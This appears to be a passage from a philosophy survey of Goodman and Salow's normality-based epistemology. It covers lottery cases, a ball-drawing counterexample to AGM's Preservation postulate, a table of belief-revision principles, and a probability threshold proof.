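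The question also offers another way to treat independent instruments. Probabilities make all the worlds in a cell comparable, so there is no single question on which Bjorn keeps all his knowledge about the other instrument, whichever one fails. But when people discuss his temperature, the context supplies a question that leaves out the scale, so "Bjorn knows his temperature" can be true in that context even though the scale is badly wrong. This answer is incomplete because nobody has yet explained how a context determines the question, a problem Goodman and Salow call urgent.

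Goodman and Salow agree with Leitgeb that in a fair lottery, nobody believes of a particular ticket that it will lose, if the question is which ticket wins. But suppose Alice holds 999 tickets, and each of a million other people holds 1,000. Alice is the least likely winner, and the probability that someone else wins is above 0.99, so the theory implies that one can know that Alice will lose, but not that any other particular person will. Goodman and Salow find this odd. They suggest also requiring that a world be much more probable by itself than another to count as sufficiently more normal, which removes the result.

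### Principles of revision that fail

A bag contains either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats. With ordinary luck, she will at some point have just enough evidence to believe that the bag is mostly red. The draw that gives her enough evidence must be red. Suppose the next ball is black. This is compatible with what she believed, since four tenths of the balls are black even if the bag is mostly red. But a red ball multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 1.2, and a black ball multiplies them by 0.8, so the two draws together multiply them by 0.96. She now has slightly less evidence that the bag is mostly red than she had before the red ball, when she did not yet believe it, so she should give up the belief.

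This violates AGM's Preservation postulate. Goodman and Salow use the example to argue against AGM without assuming their own theory. It requires only that someone can come to believe in the bias by drawing enough balls. They examine five principles, all of which follow from AGM, and reject four:

| Principle | Verdict | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Learning something compatible with her beliefs removes no belief (Preservation) | rejected | The coin lands tails on the first flip, and "within seven flips" becomes "within eight" |
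| Learning something compatible with her beliefs never makes her believe the opposite of what she believed | rejected | She believes that the bag is biased, and a long run of further draws convinces her that it is not |
| Learning something she already believes adds no belief | rejected | She learns that the coin landed heads within seven flips, and now believes that it took at most six |
| Learning something she already believes removes no belief | rejected | She expects an atom to survive a short while but to decay before a certain date; it survives, and she moves the date back |
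| Learning something she already believes never makes her believe the opposite of what she believed | accepted for high thresholds | none |

The third case comes from the distinction between evidence and belief. At first the agent only believes that the coin landed heads within seven flips, and this belief already uses up the small risk of error that the threshold allows. Once she learns it and it becomes part of her evidence, the probability of at most six flips rises from 0.984 to 0.992, which is enough for her to believe that six flips sufficed. Her new evidence has changed the relation ≫, whereas an announcement does not change the order in a plausibility model. The atom case depends on a question about the agent's own position in time, such as how much longer the atom will last.

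AGM's Preservation postulate holds again if neither normality relation changes with the evidence, all the worlds in a cell are comparable, and every difference in normality is sufficient. An ordinary plausibility model makes these three assumptions. If only the third assumption is dropped, Preservation can fail, but the three principles about learning what the agent already believes and the principle against reversals still hold.

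Goodman and Salow accept the principle that someone who believes p and q will not come to believe ¬q by learning p. This holds if belief requires a probability of at least t, where t is greater than (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Suppose someone believes p and q, but would believe ¬q after learning p. Then p has a probability of at least t, and ¬q has a probability of at least t given p, so p and ¬q are both true with a probability of at least t². But q also has a probability of at least t, so ¬q has a probability of at most 1 − t. Hence t² is at most 1 − t, which is impossible when t exceeds (√5 − 1)/2.
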